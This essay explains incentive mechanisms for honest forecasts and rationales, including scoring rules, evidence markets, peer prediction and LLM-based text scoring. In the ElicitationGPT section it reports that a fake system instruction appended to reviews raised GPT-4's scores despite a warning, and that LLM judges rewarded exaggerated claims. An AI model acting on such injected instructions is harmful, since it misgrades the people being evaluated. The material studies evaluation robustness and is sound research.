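Suppose two forecasters start from a probability of 0.5, and each moves to 0.7 after seeing some evidence. If their evidence is independent, a reader should multiply their odds of 7 to 3, which gives 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.84. If both relied on the same fact, the second forecast adds nothing and the reader should stay at 0.7. The reader can't tell which case applies from the forecasts alone, because both are 0.7 either way. If he knows only that forecasters typically share half their information, the best compromise in Srinivasan and colleagues' model is about 0.76.

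In the model, an expert's information consists of small independent pieces, some of which other experts also have. A forecast shows only what the pieces add up to, while a rationale shows the pieces themselves, so later experts can add what is new and ignore repeats. If any two experts share half their information, two forecasts without reasons move an ideal reader's log odds 1.33 times as far, on average, as one expert's forecast does, and two forecasts with reasons move them 1.5 times as far.

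How long reasons keep their advantage over bare forecasts depends on how quickly experts run out of new things to say. If they run out as fast as the model allows, bare forecasts eventually catch up and reasons only save time. Otherwise, the advantage is permanent. However, a reader needs at least two rationales to spot repeated points.

### Paying for the change in a supervisor's forecast

The mechanism works as follows:

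1. An expert reads all the earlier reports and the supervisor's latest forecast, then works out her own forecast.
2. She sends the supervisor her forecast, with or without written reasons.
3. The supervisor, who has no information of his own, updates his forecast and reports it to the payer. The next expert then takes her turn.
4. Once everyone knows the outcome, the payer rewards the supervisor for each of his forecasts with a logarithmic score. Each expert's pay depends on how much his score changed after her report.

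Economists call this way of paying for a change in score a *market scoring rule*. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it for prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. If the supervisor's probability for what happened goes from p to p′, the expert earns a × ln(p′/p), where a is a dollar amount that sets the scale of the payment.

Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of no launch at 0.5, and the forecaster moves him to 0.7, her true belief. She earns 0.336 units if there is no launch and loses 0.511 if there is one, so she expects 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 units. Exaggerating would lower her expected pay, as it would under any strictly proper rule.

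If she values the effort of writing at $2, she gains by writing only if a unit is worth more than about $24.30. At that scale, she receives about $8.20 if there is no launch and owes about $12.40 if there is one. The payer would therefore need to take deposits or give everyone a starting sum.

Srinivasan and colleagues set the payment scale using the average improvement they expect from an expert at that stage. The resulting payment may be too small for an expert with weak evidence. If she could move the supervisor only from 0.5 to 0.55, she would expect to earn about 0.005 units, or 12 cents, so she would rather stay silent than spend $2 on writing.

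So far, even an expert with strong evidence has no incentive to explain it. If the supervisor trusts her, he will move to 0.7 whether or not she gives reasons, and she saves $2 by leaving the text box empty. But without her reasons, later experts can't tell what evidence she has already counted, which makes the supervisor's later forecasts worse. So he announces in advance that he will ignore any forecast without reasons.

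The experts have to believe that the supervisor will ignore any forecast that comes without reasons. But if he receives a trustworthy forecast of 0.7 without reasons, ignoring it leaves him an expected 0.082 units worse off, so he will be tempted to use it. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that he keeps his word. They also suggest using a language model as the supervisor, since it would not need to be paid. Software could then enforce the rule by withholding from the model any forecast submitted with an empty text box.

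If the supervisor doesn't accept "I had a hunch" as a reason, a forecaster who honestly reports a hunch earns nothing under this rule. Telling the 2017 story instead, at $50 a unit, earns her an expected $4.11 before the cost of writing it.

### Any reason that fits the forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium of their mechanism. They note, however, that the equilibrium is strictly truthful for forecasts but only weakly truthful for rationales, because any rationale that fits the forecast earns the same reward.

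Suppose the forecaster's 0.7 comes from a friend in the diplomatic service, who told her that talks with North Korea are going well. She would rather not mention him, so she writes instead that launches have been rare, which she hasn't checked. Either reason would move a reader from 0.5 to 0.7, so with either, she stands to earn 0.336 or lose 0.511. She would lose out only if her reason didn't match her number, because the supervisor could then ignore her report.

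The lie may still mislead the next forecaster, so Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also rewarding each expert for the supervisor's later scores. The table tests this idea. In every row, a second forecaster has really checked the launch record, which is as strong evidence as the friend's news.

| First forecaster's real reason | Reason she gives | Supervisor's final forecast | Forecast the evidence supports | Expected change in his score after the second report |
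|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's news | Friend's news | 0.84 | 0.84 | +0.057 |
| Friend's news | Launch record | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Launch record | Launch record | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Launch record | Friend's news | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.066 |

In the second row, the second forecaster thinks the supervisor has already counted the launch record, so adds nothing. In the fourth row, the supervisor counts the record twice. If the payer adds $10 for each unit of later improvement, the first forecaster earns 57 cents more by telling the truth than by lying when her real reason is the friend's news, and 66 cents more when it is the launch record.

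The repair works in this example, but it depends on later forecasters. If she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will bring the launch record, honesty is worth about 6 cents to her. The last expert still has a weak incentive because no one forecasts after her. If later forecasters don't read rationales, honesty earns nothing extra. Srinivasan and colleagues give the repair one sentence in their main text and don't say how large the extra payment should be.

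The repair can also pay the forecaster for a false account of how she reached her number, and a larger payment would not solve this. Suppose her hunches are worthless, but the 2017 launch happens to justify 0.7 by itself. If she looks up the launch afterwards and gives it as her reason, the supervisor ends up with the right forecast, and later forecasters know not to count the launch again. She is therefore paid in full, though she would have earned nothing for honestly reporting her hunches.

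The model leaves out this case because it assumes that people believe exactly what their evidence implies, so an expert who lists all her evidence has also explained her belief. For real forecasters, listing the evidence can be very different from explaining the belief.

### Trading evidence alongside forecasts

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) lets people submit a forecast, evidence or both. The paper mistakenly describes the deliberation mechanism as collecting only rationales, but that mechanism also collects forecasts. Unlike the deliberation mechanism, *Evidence Markets* lets forecasters bet on a hunch without explaining it.

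The market uses Hanson's rule, but the dollar value of a unit of score falls as good evidence accumulates. A forecaster receives the new value times the log of her probability for what happened, minus the old value times the log of the previous forecaster's probability. Suppose a unit is worth $100, the market is at 0.5 and her evidence lowers the value to $90. If she leaves the forecast at 0.5, she earns (100 − 90) × ln 2 = $6.93 whatever happens. If the market is at 0.9 and she agrees with that forecast, the same evidence earns her $3.25 on average. Evidence therefore earns more when the forecast is closer to 0.5. A forecaster who submits evidence without changing the forecast can't lose money.

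Hossain and colleagues prove that if an outside event settles the question, a forecaster does best by reporting her true forecast and all her evidence, whatever other people do. The payer's total loss is also limited, to $69.31 in this example. They also prove that an equivalent market can sell shares in each outcome, as commercial prediction markets do, and accept trades while it is still checking evidence.

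The proofs assume that people already have their evidence and that submitting it costs nothing. They also apply to each trade by itself. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) warn that traders in prediction markets may bluff, hoping to correct the price later and profit from the error. Someone who trades twice in an evidence market might do the same.

Some questions have no outside event to settle them, such as which of two language models is better at a task. The market then picks an answer by a lottery weighted by its own evidence, so people could gain by withholding some of that evidence. Hossain and colleagues limit this gain by making the lottery more random. In one setting, someone who holds 5 of the 100 pieces of evidence can shift the chance of either of two answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. But even if all 100 pieces favour the same answer, the lottery picks it only 73 per cent of the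 time.

### Forged evidence

Hossain and colleagues' theorems assume that people can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In real markets, people can forge it too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes fake polls that confused users of PredictIt, a political betting site. In 2017, the organisation Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald thought the pollsters mainly wanted to fool the press, and the pollsters denied trying to move the market. Even so, anyone who had bet against Stabenow beforehand could have sold at a profit.

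Hossain and colleagues rely on a language model to catch forgeries. When an outside event will settle the question, the model forecasts the outcome before and after reading the evidence, and the payment for the evidence rises with the size of the change. They expect a competent model to ignore false or repeated claims. But the formula rewards movement in either direction, so a forged poll that misleads the model earns as much as a real one that moves the forecast equally far, and two contradictory forged polls could both earn money.

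When the evidence itself decides the question, a forgery can also change the answer, so Hossain and colleagues add a way to challenge the model's decisions:

1. The model accepts or rejects a piece of evidence and gives its reasons.
2. For a limited time, anyone who disagrees can bid for the right to challenge the decision by offering to stake money on it.
3. The highest bidder writes a counter-argument, and the model decides again with the whole exchange in front of it.
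4. If the model changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

If a challenger must stake $10 to win $2, a challenge pays on average only when it has more than an 83 per cent chance of succeeding, so people will leave a lot of doubtful evidence unchallenged. Someone who has bet $100 on the decision might challenge even genuine evidence. Hossain and colleagues accept that the market would need limits on stakes to stop wealthy traders from dominating disputes, and that everything still depends on the model. They also don't fine people for submitting forgeries, though they suggest that requiring a stake with each submission might help.

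A dispute can show whether a poll took place, but not whether the forecaster based the forecast on it, so the forecaster would still earn full pay for the 2017 launch.

### How tournaments have rewarded rationales

Forecasting tournaments have mostly paid for accuracy and treated reasons as optional. In the Good Judgment Project, which took part in an IARPA tournament from 2011 to 2015, organisers encouraged forecasters to explain their forecasts but didn't require it. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), the top 2 per cent of forecasters earned the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference.

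Many forecasters did the minimum. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined 424,764 rationales from the project and found that ten short phrases accounted for about 175,000 of them. "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared more than 37,000 times.

Ranking forecasters against each other gives them another reason to say little, because a good explanation helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, come with blank comments. They add that if someone with a good record forecasts 100 per cent and leaves the comment blank, others may still guess that she knows something.

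In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, many of them decades away. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the aim as rewarding persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be checked in time, so the organisers gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well.

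The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters had much effect on the other group's views. One participant recalled that other people's notes often seemed hastily written and that feedback usually took more than a week. This lack of persuasion doesn't show whether the bonuses made rationales more or less honest, because sincere reasons can fail to persuade.

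Shortly before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed that teams of top forecasters predict each other's judgements, including which explanations the other team would find insightful. This could help a payer find useful explanations without waiting decades for the forecasts to resolve, but it wouldn't show whether a writer believed her explanation when she made her forecast.

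### What accurate forecasters write

Karvetski and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, score 55,463 of the Good Judgment Project's rationales, each at least ten words long, for 60 patterns of reasoning. A combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasts than the best ones.

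Rationales for accurate forecasts tended to include facts and concrete details, consider timing, and match the number the forecaster gave. Rationales that relied on gut feeling, oversimplified or expressed extreme confidence tended to accompany worse forecasts. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) similarly found that forecasters who made more uncertain statements were more accurate.

Human readers noticed many of the same patterns but gave too much credit for length. In the project's final season, other forecasters rated 5,190 of the rationales according to the training guidelines. The table compares their average ratings with the model's combined score and with the helpfulness ratings readers gave 42,809 rationales in a later study.

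| Correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts | Final season | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Combined score from the language model | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The later readers did slightly better than the model, so the model has no general advantage on single forecasts. The model was better at identifying accurate forecasters in both datasets, although the difference in the final season could be due to chance. Longer rationales got higher ratings in both datasets, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.53 between ratings and the square root of the word count. In the final season, length was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.03).

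These results help a payer decide which forecasts to trust. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) also found that the text helps combine many people's forecasts into one answer. But a bonus for these patterns would have the same flaw as a bonus for a grader's marks, because the 2017 story would score better than an honest account of a hunch.

The patterns might also stop predicting accuracy once people had a reason to fake them. Karvetski and colleagues report that randomly assigned training in probability raised scores for factual and statistical reasoning. The training may have changed how people thought, but the result also shows that forecasters can learn to write text that scores well.

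### What researchers have tested on people

Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing the deliberation mechanism experimentally to future work, and Hossain and colleagues report no experiment with their market. The case for both designs therefore rests on proofs about ideal reasoners. The tournaments have involved people, but paid them in other ways.

A small experiment in the second part of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* came somewhat closer. Forecasters predicted what an evaluator would conclude about various claims after 45 minutes of research, and wrote comments explaining their predictions. They earned a base sum, plus more the further their predictions outperformed the group's combined forecast. But the formula paid them for their own predictions, not for any change their comments made to other people's predictions, so the experiment didn't test the main idea of the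 deliberation mechanism.

In a direct test, experimenters could give each forecaster one of several clues at random and ask for a forecast with reasons. Some forecasters would receive a flat fee, some would earn money for improving the supervisor's forecast, and the rest would earn money both for that and for improvements after later reports. Because the experimenters would know who received which clue, they could count how often people in each group cited a clue they had not received.

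## Scoring a text against other texts

The missile question had an answer by October, so a payer could find out whether a rationale had improved anyone's forecast. No event will settle whether a scientific paper is interesting or a restaurant's service is slow, but a payer can still compare what different people say about the paper or the restaurant. *Peer prediction* uses this comparison to set payments, rewarding a report according to how well it predicts someone else's.

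### The Bayesian Truth Serum

If a payer simply rewarded agreement, everyone would give whichever answer they thought most popular. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of the others will pick each one. Her score is

ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ_j x_j ln(p_j / x_j).

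In the first part, k is the answer she gave, x_k is the share of people who gave it, and y_k is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it, which is computed from the average of their logarithms. The second part scores her own predictions p_j against the actual shares x_j, and the payer chooses its weight, α.

Suppose 30 per cent of respondents give an answer, but respondents predicted on average that only 20 per cent would. Each person who gave that answer earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405 from the first part. If there was one other answer, with an average prediction of 80 per cent, the 70 per cent who chose it each earn ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134. The minority does better, which would never happen if the payer rewarded agreement. The second part is zero for someone whose predictions were exactly right and negative for everyone else. Someone who predicted 20 and 80 per cent loses 0.028α.

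Honesty raises a person's expected score because people treat their own answer as evidence about other people's. Suppose the organisers ask forecasters whether they relied mainly on a hunch or on the historical record. Everyone starts out believing that the share who relied on a hunch is either 20 or 60 per cent, with equal probability. A forecaster who relied on a hunch now thinks 60 per cent is three times as likely as 20, so she predicts a share of 50 per cent. One who used the record predicts 33 per cent. The forecaster who relied on a hunch therefore expects the true share to be higher than the group's average prediction. The table shows the expected first part of the score in a large group where everyone else is honest.

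| What really moved the forecaster | Answers "hunch" | Answers "record" |
|---|---|---|
| A hunch | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| The record | −0.28 | 0.05 |

This payment rewards people for stating their real reason, at least when the reason fits one of the listed answers and they know what it was. But it works only if the others are honest. Suppose there are 1,000 forecasters, the form accepts no prediction below 1 per cent, and everyone else answers "record" and predicts as few hunches as the form allows. Someone who admits to a hunch scores ln(0.001/0.01) = −2.30, compared with 0.01 for going along with the rest. If α is 1, the group's scores always sum to zero, so the forecasters lose nothing as a group by settling on the same false answer. If α is smaller, they earn more on average by all being honest, about 0.03 each in this example when α is one half.

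Prelec's proof also assumes a very large group whose members start from the same beliefs. Later researchers adapted the method to smaller groups. Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods of this type and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

### From ratings to reviews

In the original form of peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the payer makes the predictions, not the people being paid. Suppose he knows that when one reviewer thinks a paper is good, another likes it 80 per cent of the time, and that when the first thinks it is bad, the second likes it 30 per cent of the time. He turns each reviewer's verdict into a forecast of a colleague's verdict and pays her the logarithmic score of that forecast. A reviewer who likes the paper tells the truth because she expects a score of −0.50 if she calls it good and −1.03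 if she calls it bad.

The payer must know those percentages, and the reviewers must share his view of them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls these shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. The problem looks hopeless for written reviews, because nobody can tabulate how often one paragraph goes with another.

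Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get round this by using a language model to estimate the probabilities. The model reads one reviewer's text and calculates how likely the other reviewer's text is, word by word. Suppose the second reviewer complains that a proof skips a case, and the model gives that complaint a probability of 1 per cent before reading the first review. If the first review mentions the same gap and raises the probability to 4 per cent, its writer's score rises by ln 4, or 1.39. A remark that would fit any paper adds nothing to the score, because it doesn't make the second review easier to predict.

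Two reviews can also resemble each other just because both are chatty or repeat phrases from the paper's abstract. Lu, Xu and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite every review in a standard format before scoring it. In a second version, the model also reads the abstract, so a reviewer earns only for what her review adds to the abstract.

The method was tested on 911 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and about 198,000 restaurant reviews. Replacing a review with one of a different paper or restaurant lowered the average score, as did deleting every other sentence. Replacing human reviews of papers with GPT-4 reviews, a stand-in for lazy work, lowered the score by 2.9 points on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 20.5. They roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that the GPT-4 review scored higher than the human one about 44 per cent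 of the time. Adding the abstract reduced this to about 36 per cent.

A careful reviewer could therefore easily earn less than a careless one on a single paper. Luck evens out over many papers, and the proofs need only a difference in expected pay, but they also require pay to rise linearly with the score. This condition fails if the payer gives $50 to everyone above some cut-off, or if the writer is very anxious to avoid a low score. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger guarantee, under which honesty gives a person the best chance of clearing any cut-off. They found that no existing method naturally offers this without strong assumptions, and they prove that their new method does so only for questions with two possible answers.

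### Why rewording shouldn't help

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one text tells a reader about another. It is zero if the texts are unrelated. In symbols, the mutual information between a writer's text X and a reference text Y is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) ln[ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every possible pair of texts, p(x,y) is the probability of seeing the pair together, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each text separately.

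Suppose half of all papers contain a faulty proof, and a trusted reference review is always right about which ones. A careful reviewer reaches the same verdict as the reference on 90 per cent of papers. The table shows what happens if she alters her verdict before submitting it.

| What she submits | Agreement with the reference | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Her real verdict, in any wording | 90% | 0.37 |
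| Her real verdict, except for a coin toss on one paper in five | 82% | 0.22 |
| "Sound" every time | 50% | 0 |
| The opposite of her verdict every time | 10% | 0.37 |

Nothing she does raises the figure above 0.37. By the *data-processing inequality*, changing a text without learning anything more about the reference can't increase its mutual information with the reference. If a polished version helped a reader predict the reference better than the original did, he could have polished the original himself and made the same prediction, so the original already contained everything he needed.

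The last row of the table shows that a consistent lie can carry as much information as the truth, because a reader who knows that someone always says the opposite of what she thinks can work out her real opinion. In practice, the methods for text use a language model that takes words at their usual meaning, so someone who reverses her verdict should lose money.

The inequality also applies only to true mutual information, which nobody can compute for free text, so a payer has to use an estimate. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if average scores are always within 0.05 of the true figure, for honest and manipulated texts alike, no manipulation can raise a writer's expected score by more than 0.10. But estimates may be much further off for manipulated texts, which can look unlike anything the model handles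 well.

The inequality also doesn't cover a writer who learns something new. When the forecaster looks up the 2017 launch after entering 0.7, she adds a fact rather than rewording her hunch. Other rationales may well mention that fact, so adding it can increase the true mutual information between her text and theirs. The payer then gets what he paid for, a text with more information about the question, though the fact had no influence on her forecast.

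### Scoring against a trusted answer

The methods above compare people who are all trying to earn money. A payer can avoid depending on their honesty by comparing each text with one from somebody he trusts. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) do this for university courses in which students review each other's homework and the instructor reviews the same homework. The system, ElicitationGPT, works as follows:

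1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of several submissions to one assignment and lists the claims they make, such as "the base case of the proof is correct".
2. For each submission, the model records whether the instructor agreed with each claim. This also shows how common each mistake is.
3. The model records whether the student's review agrees with each claim, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
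4. A proper scoring rule compares the two records, and the payer combines the scores for the separate claims.

Suppose the instructor finds a mistake in the base case in 20 per cent of submissions. One of the scoring rules gives a student these scores for that claim:

| The student's review | Instructor finds a mistake | Instructor finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a mistake | 1 | 0.375 |
| Calls the base case correct | 0 | 0.625 |
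| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who read the submission and knows the answer does best by giving it, and she scores highest for catching the rarer problem. A student who never opened it expects exactly 0.5 whatever she writes, so bluffing neither raises nor lowers her expected score. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives these values. Wu and Hartline's printed formula for text swaps the 0 and the 0.375, and under it a student who knew nothing could expect 0.575 by calling the base case correct.

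The proof assumes that a student either knows what the instructor will say about a claim or has no idea. A student who is 60 per cent sure of a mistake would get the highest expected score, 0.75, by reporting it outright, because the system doesn't let students express partial confidence.

Wu and Hartline also wanted to stop students earning points for easy remarks about length or tidiness. One version of their method groups the claims into topics and counts only the two topics with the most claims, on the theory that topics with many separate points take more work to judge. In three courses, this version's rankings of students correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with rankings based on the instructor's scores for the reviews. Asking GPT-4 directly for a score did better in two of the courses (0.84 and 0.73) and worse in the third (0.43). But the direct approach was easy to cheat. When the researchers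 ended each review with a fake system instruction asking for a slightly higher score, GPT-4's scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt included a warning that reviews might contain such tricks.

Rankings by the two-topic version also correlated at 0.59 to 0.65 with rankings by the students' overall course grades, compared with only about 0.5 for the instructor's scores of the same reviews. The system may have been less erratic than the instructor, but the courses had only 23, 24 and 12 students, and good students don't always write good reviews.

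A truthful rule can still give scores that an instructor finds odd. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore looked for the proper scoring rule that came closest to the instructor's scores on each assignment, by adjusting how much each claim counted. On an assignment about comparing the growth of functions, the chosen rule gave a lot of weight to claims about correctness and almost none to claims about clarity. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's, compared with 0.29 for a version of ElicitationGPT that weighted every claim equally. Each assignment had only about 23 student reviews, so the fitted rule might match the instructor's scores less well on new reviews.

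They also tested giving every review the same score, which is weakly truthful for the same reason a flat fee is. The constant score was closer to the instructor's marks, with an average squared error of 3.7, compared with 9.5 for unadjusted ElicitationGPT. Their fitted rule reduced the error to 1.7.

Both systems give a student nothing for finding a flaw that no instructor review of the assignment mentions. ElicitationGPT can even penalise her, because it treats the instructor's silence about a claim as approval. Suppose the instructor criticised the base case in other submissions but overlooked a mistake in this one. A student who reports the mistake scores 0.375, whereas she would score 0.5 if she left it out.

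### How well the scores resist manipulation

Xu and colleagues compared several scoring methods on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They degraded texts by removing information, for example by deleting every other sentence or replacing a review with one based on the abstract alone. They also manipulated texts to try to raise the score without adding information, for example by rephrasing them, adding empty sentences or making every claim more extreme. A method failed a degradation test if the average score didn't clearly fall, and failed a manipulation test if the average score clearly rose.

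Their best new method splits the reference into separate claims and asks a language model which of them the writer's text supports. The score is the share of claims supported, minus the same share for references about other items. If a review supports six of the eight claims in a colleague's review of the same paper, and a quarter of the claims in reviews of other papers, it scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A sentence such as "the experiments could be broader" supports claims in both groups, so its effect on the score tends to cancel out.

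| Scoring method | Correlation with human ratings | Manipulation tests failed, out of 30 | Degradation tests failed, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model gives a score directly (four models) | 0.21 to 0.63 | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| How much the text raises the probability of the reference | 0.11 to 0.48 | 7 | 5 |
| Whether the whole text matches its own reference better than others | 0.04 to 0.29 | 0 | 15 |
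| The same comparison, claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0 | 3 |

The correlations cover the four datasets with suitable human ratings. On each dataset, a language-model judge's scores correlated most strongly with the human ratings. A payer who checked only these correlations would pick a language-model judge, and writers could then raise their pay by polishing and exaggerating. When Xu and colleagues overstated every claim in one class's peer reviews, for instance by calling a reasonable approach groundbreaking, all four judges gave the reviews higher scores.

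The comparison doesn't depend much on a capable model. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the manipulation tests when used as a judge, but none when used only to identify which claims a text supported. All four judges were older or smaller than the strongest models now available, and a newer one might be harder to manipulate.

A method can pass every manipulation test because it is insensitive to changes in the text. A flat fee would pass all 30, since nothing raises it, but fail all 37 degradation tests. Insensitivity partly explains the results of the whole-text comparison in the third row. The claim-by-claim version is more impressive because it also detected most of the missing information.

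All three of its failures involved superficial texts that a model had written from a headline and opening paragraph or from the question alone. Some judges did worse on these texts, and on medical questions they preferred the superficial answers by a wide margin. The medical test may be unfair to them, because an answer that a capable model writes from the question alone can sometimes be better than the answer it replaced, which was also machine-written.

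The tests also used a fixed list of tricks, and nobody was paid based on the scores. Xu and colleagues recommend adding an opponent who keeps searching for texts that score well. People whose pay depended on the scores would do this searching themselves.

### When writers settle on the same text

In some of those tests, the reference was another person's review. If the payer also pays that person, both writers can change what they write, which brings back the problem of dishonest equilibria. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative equilibria in peer prediction can pay at least as well as honesty.

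Suppose forecasters agree, or come to expect, that everyone will write "Things will probably stay as they are" under every question. A language model that has read one of these rationales can very easily predict the next. If the payer scores a rationale by the probability the model then assigns to a colleague's text, as Lu, Xu and colleagues do in their basic definition, these forecasters earn close to the maximum. A detailed honest rationale is much harder to predict word for word, so honest groups would earn less.

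Subtracting the match with other questions defeats that agreement, because the stock sentence supports the rationales for all questions equally and everyone scores zero. But forecasters can instead copy a detail from each question, such as "This concerns a North Korean missile". Every rationale for the missile question then supports the others for that question and none of those for other questions, so they all score the full 1. The forecasters don't need to communicate, because each can take the detail from the question.

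Even people who don't want to cheat may rely on a low-effort cue of this kind. If a forecaster expects her colleagues to mention only the obvious, extra research won't improve her score. Lu, Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of peer grading by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, who found an equilibrium in which everyone uses a shortcut that takes little effort, and no alternative would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

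Giving the language model the abstract, as in the second version of their method, makes such cues worthless. For the missile question, the payer could give the model the question, its background notes and the first page of search results, so that forecasters would earn nothing for repeating any of it. This removes the reward for adding the 2017 launch after making the forecast, but it also removes the reward for a forecaster who based her forecast on that launch. The payer would be discouraging forecasters from giving obvious reasons, even when those are their real reasons.

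A trusted reference protects against these agreements better, because its author doesn't share in the bonus. The payer could commission a careful analysis for a random tenth of the questions and score rationales only on those, with larger bonuses to make up for the unscored questions. This would cost more, and the writers would try to predict what the trusted analyst will say.

### Informative texts with the wrong reasons

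Even without any such agreement, these methods reward writers for giving information about the item, whether or not it explains how they reached their judgements. Suppose our forecaster had a hunch and another forecaster copied a teammate. Each looks up the launch record afterwards and writes that the last launch was in 2017. Their texts support each other perfectly. If the payer offers $5 times the claim-by-claim score, and neither text matches rationales for other questions, each forecaster earns $5 for a reason that played no part in either forecast.

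If the first forecaster admits to a hunch while the second cites the launch record, the first earns nothing. If both are honest, neither earns anything, because "I had a hunch" doesn't help a reader predict what someone who copied a teammate will write. Both do better if they falsely cite the launch record than if they both tell the truth. They can do this without knowing each other, because the launch record is the first thing anyone finds.

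An unusual true reason has the same problem. The forecaster whose friend in the diplomatic service told her that talks were going well may know something important, but no one else will mention it, so reporting it supports none of the claims in their texts. If three of the five claims in a colleague's rationale concern past launches, she can earn $3 by writing about those and nothing by reporting her friend's news. The Bayesian Truth Serum treats minority answers more favorably, but only those that turn out to be more common than people predicted, which can't help a reason that only one person has.

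*Theorist Toolbox* describes the general difficulty with peer prediction, which works only if what a person privately knows is related to the report that the payer compares it with. If the two are unrelated, saying the same thing every time earns at least as much as honesty. Two careful reviewers' opinions of a proof are related because they read the same proof, but two forecasters may reach a probability of 0.7 by unrelated reasoning.

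People's routes to their answers are sometimes correlated, as in the example where a forecaster with a hunch expected more people to have hunches. A payer could use that correlation by asking people to tick a box for their reason, separately from the written rationale, so that their reasons can be compared. But most people have several reasons, and the boxes make them pick one. Yu (2026) points out in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that existing peer-prediction methods give people no incentive to compress detailed private information, such as a review, honestly into a simpler report.

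Yu proposes paying people according to how closely their ranking of a list matches someone else's. Each pair of items that both people put in the same order raises the score, and each pair they put in opposite orders lowers it. If two forecasters rank three reasons (a hunch, the launch record and a teammate's forecast) and disagree about one pair, the score is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Yu proves that honest ranking is best under a broad class of models, roughly those in which a person's own ranking is a good guide to other people's. That assumption seems reasonable for ranking types of sushi, one of the paper's datasets, but less so for ranking one's own reasons when everybody knows which ones look respectable. A forecaster who expects others to put the launch record first will score better by doing the same, even if she hadn't thought about it until she saw the list.

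## Checking sources, work records and authorship

The forecaster's browser history might reveal that she looked up the 2017 launch after she had entered 0.7, which comparing rationales with one another won't. A payer can ask a few randomly chosen writers for such records and fine anyone whose account the records contradict. An audit works even if nobody else objects to the rationale, unlike the staked disputes in Hossain and colleagues' market or a challenge from a paid rival.

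### How large the fine has to be

In the grading example, the forecaster earned $3 more for an invented analysis than for an honest account of her hunch. Suppose the payer audits 10 per cent of rationales and an audit catches 60 per cent of fabrications. If she lies, she has a 6 per cent chance of being fined, so the fine has to be at least $50 to offset the extra $3 on average.

Honest writers will sometimes fail too. Someone who remembered the 2017 launch without looking it up has no search to show for it. If audits wrongly fail 5 per cent of honest rationales, an honest writer has a 0.5 per cent chance of a fine, and lying raises that chance by only 5.5 percentage points. The fine must now reach about $54.50. In general, it must be at least

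G / (a × (d − f)),

where G is the gain from lying, a is the share of rationales audited, d is the share of fabrications that an audit catches and f is the share of honest rationales that it wrongly fails. If d and f are equal, no fine is large enough, because liars and honest writers pay it equally often. A dislike of lying helps. If the forecaster would give up $1 to avoid the lie, a fine of about $36 is enough.

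If the fine is $54.50, an honest writer loses an average of 27 cents per rationale to wrongful fines. The payer could add 27 cents to the fee, but someone who honestly answers 100 questions would still have a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful fine. She might reasonably refuse to take part, or mention only the reasons she can document.

### Why fines are hard to collect

Paid participants rarely put down a deposit, so the payer can usually only withhold their pay. The forecaster then risks losing $8 if they invent an analysis and $5 if they tell the truth. With the same error rates, the payer would have to audit about two-thirds of the rationales to make honesty the better choice.

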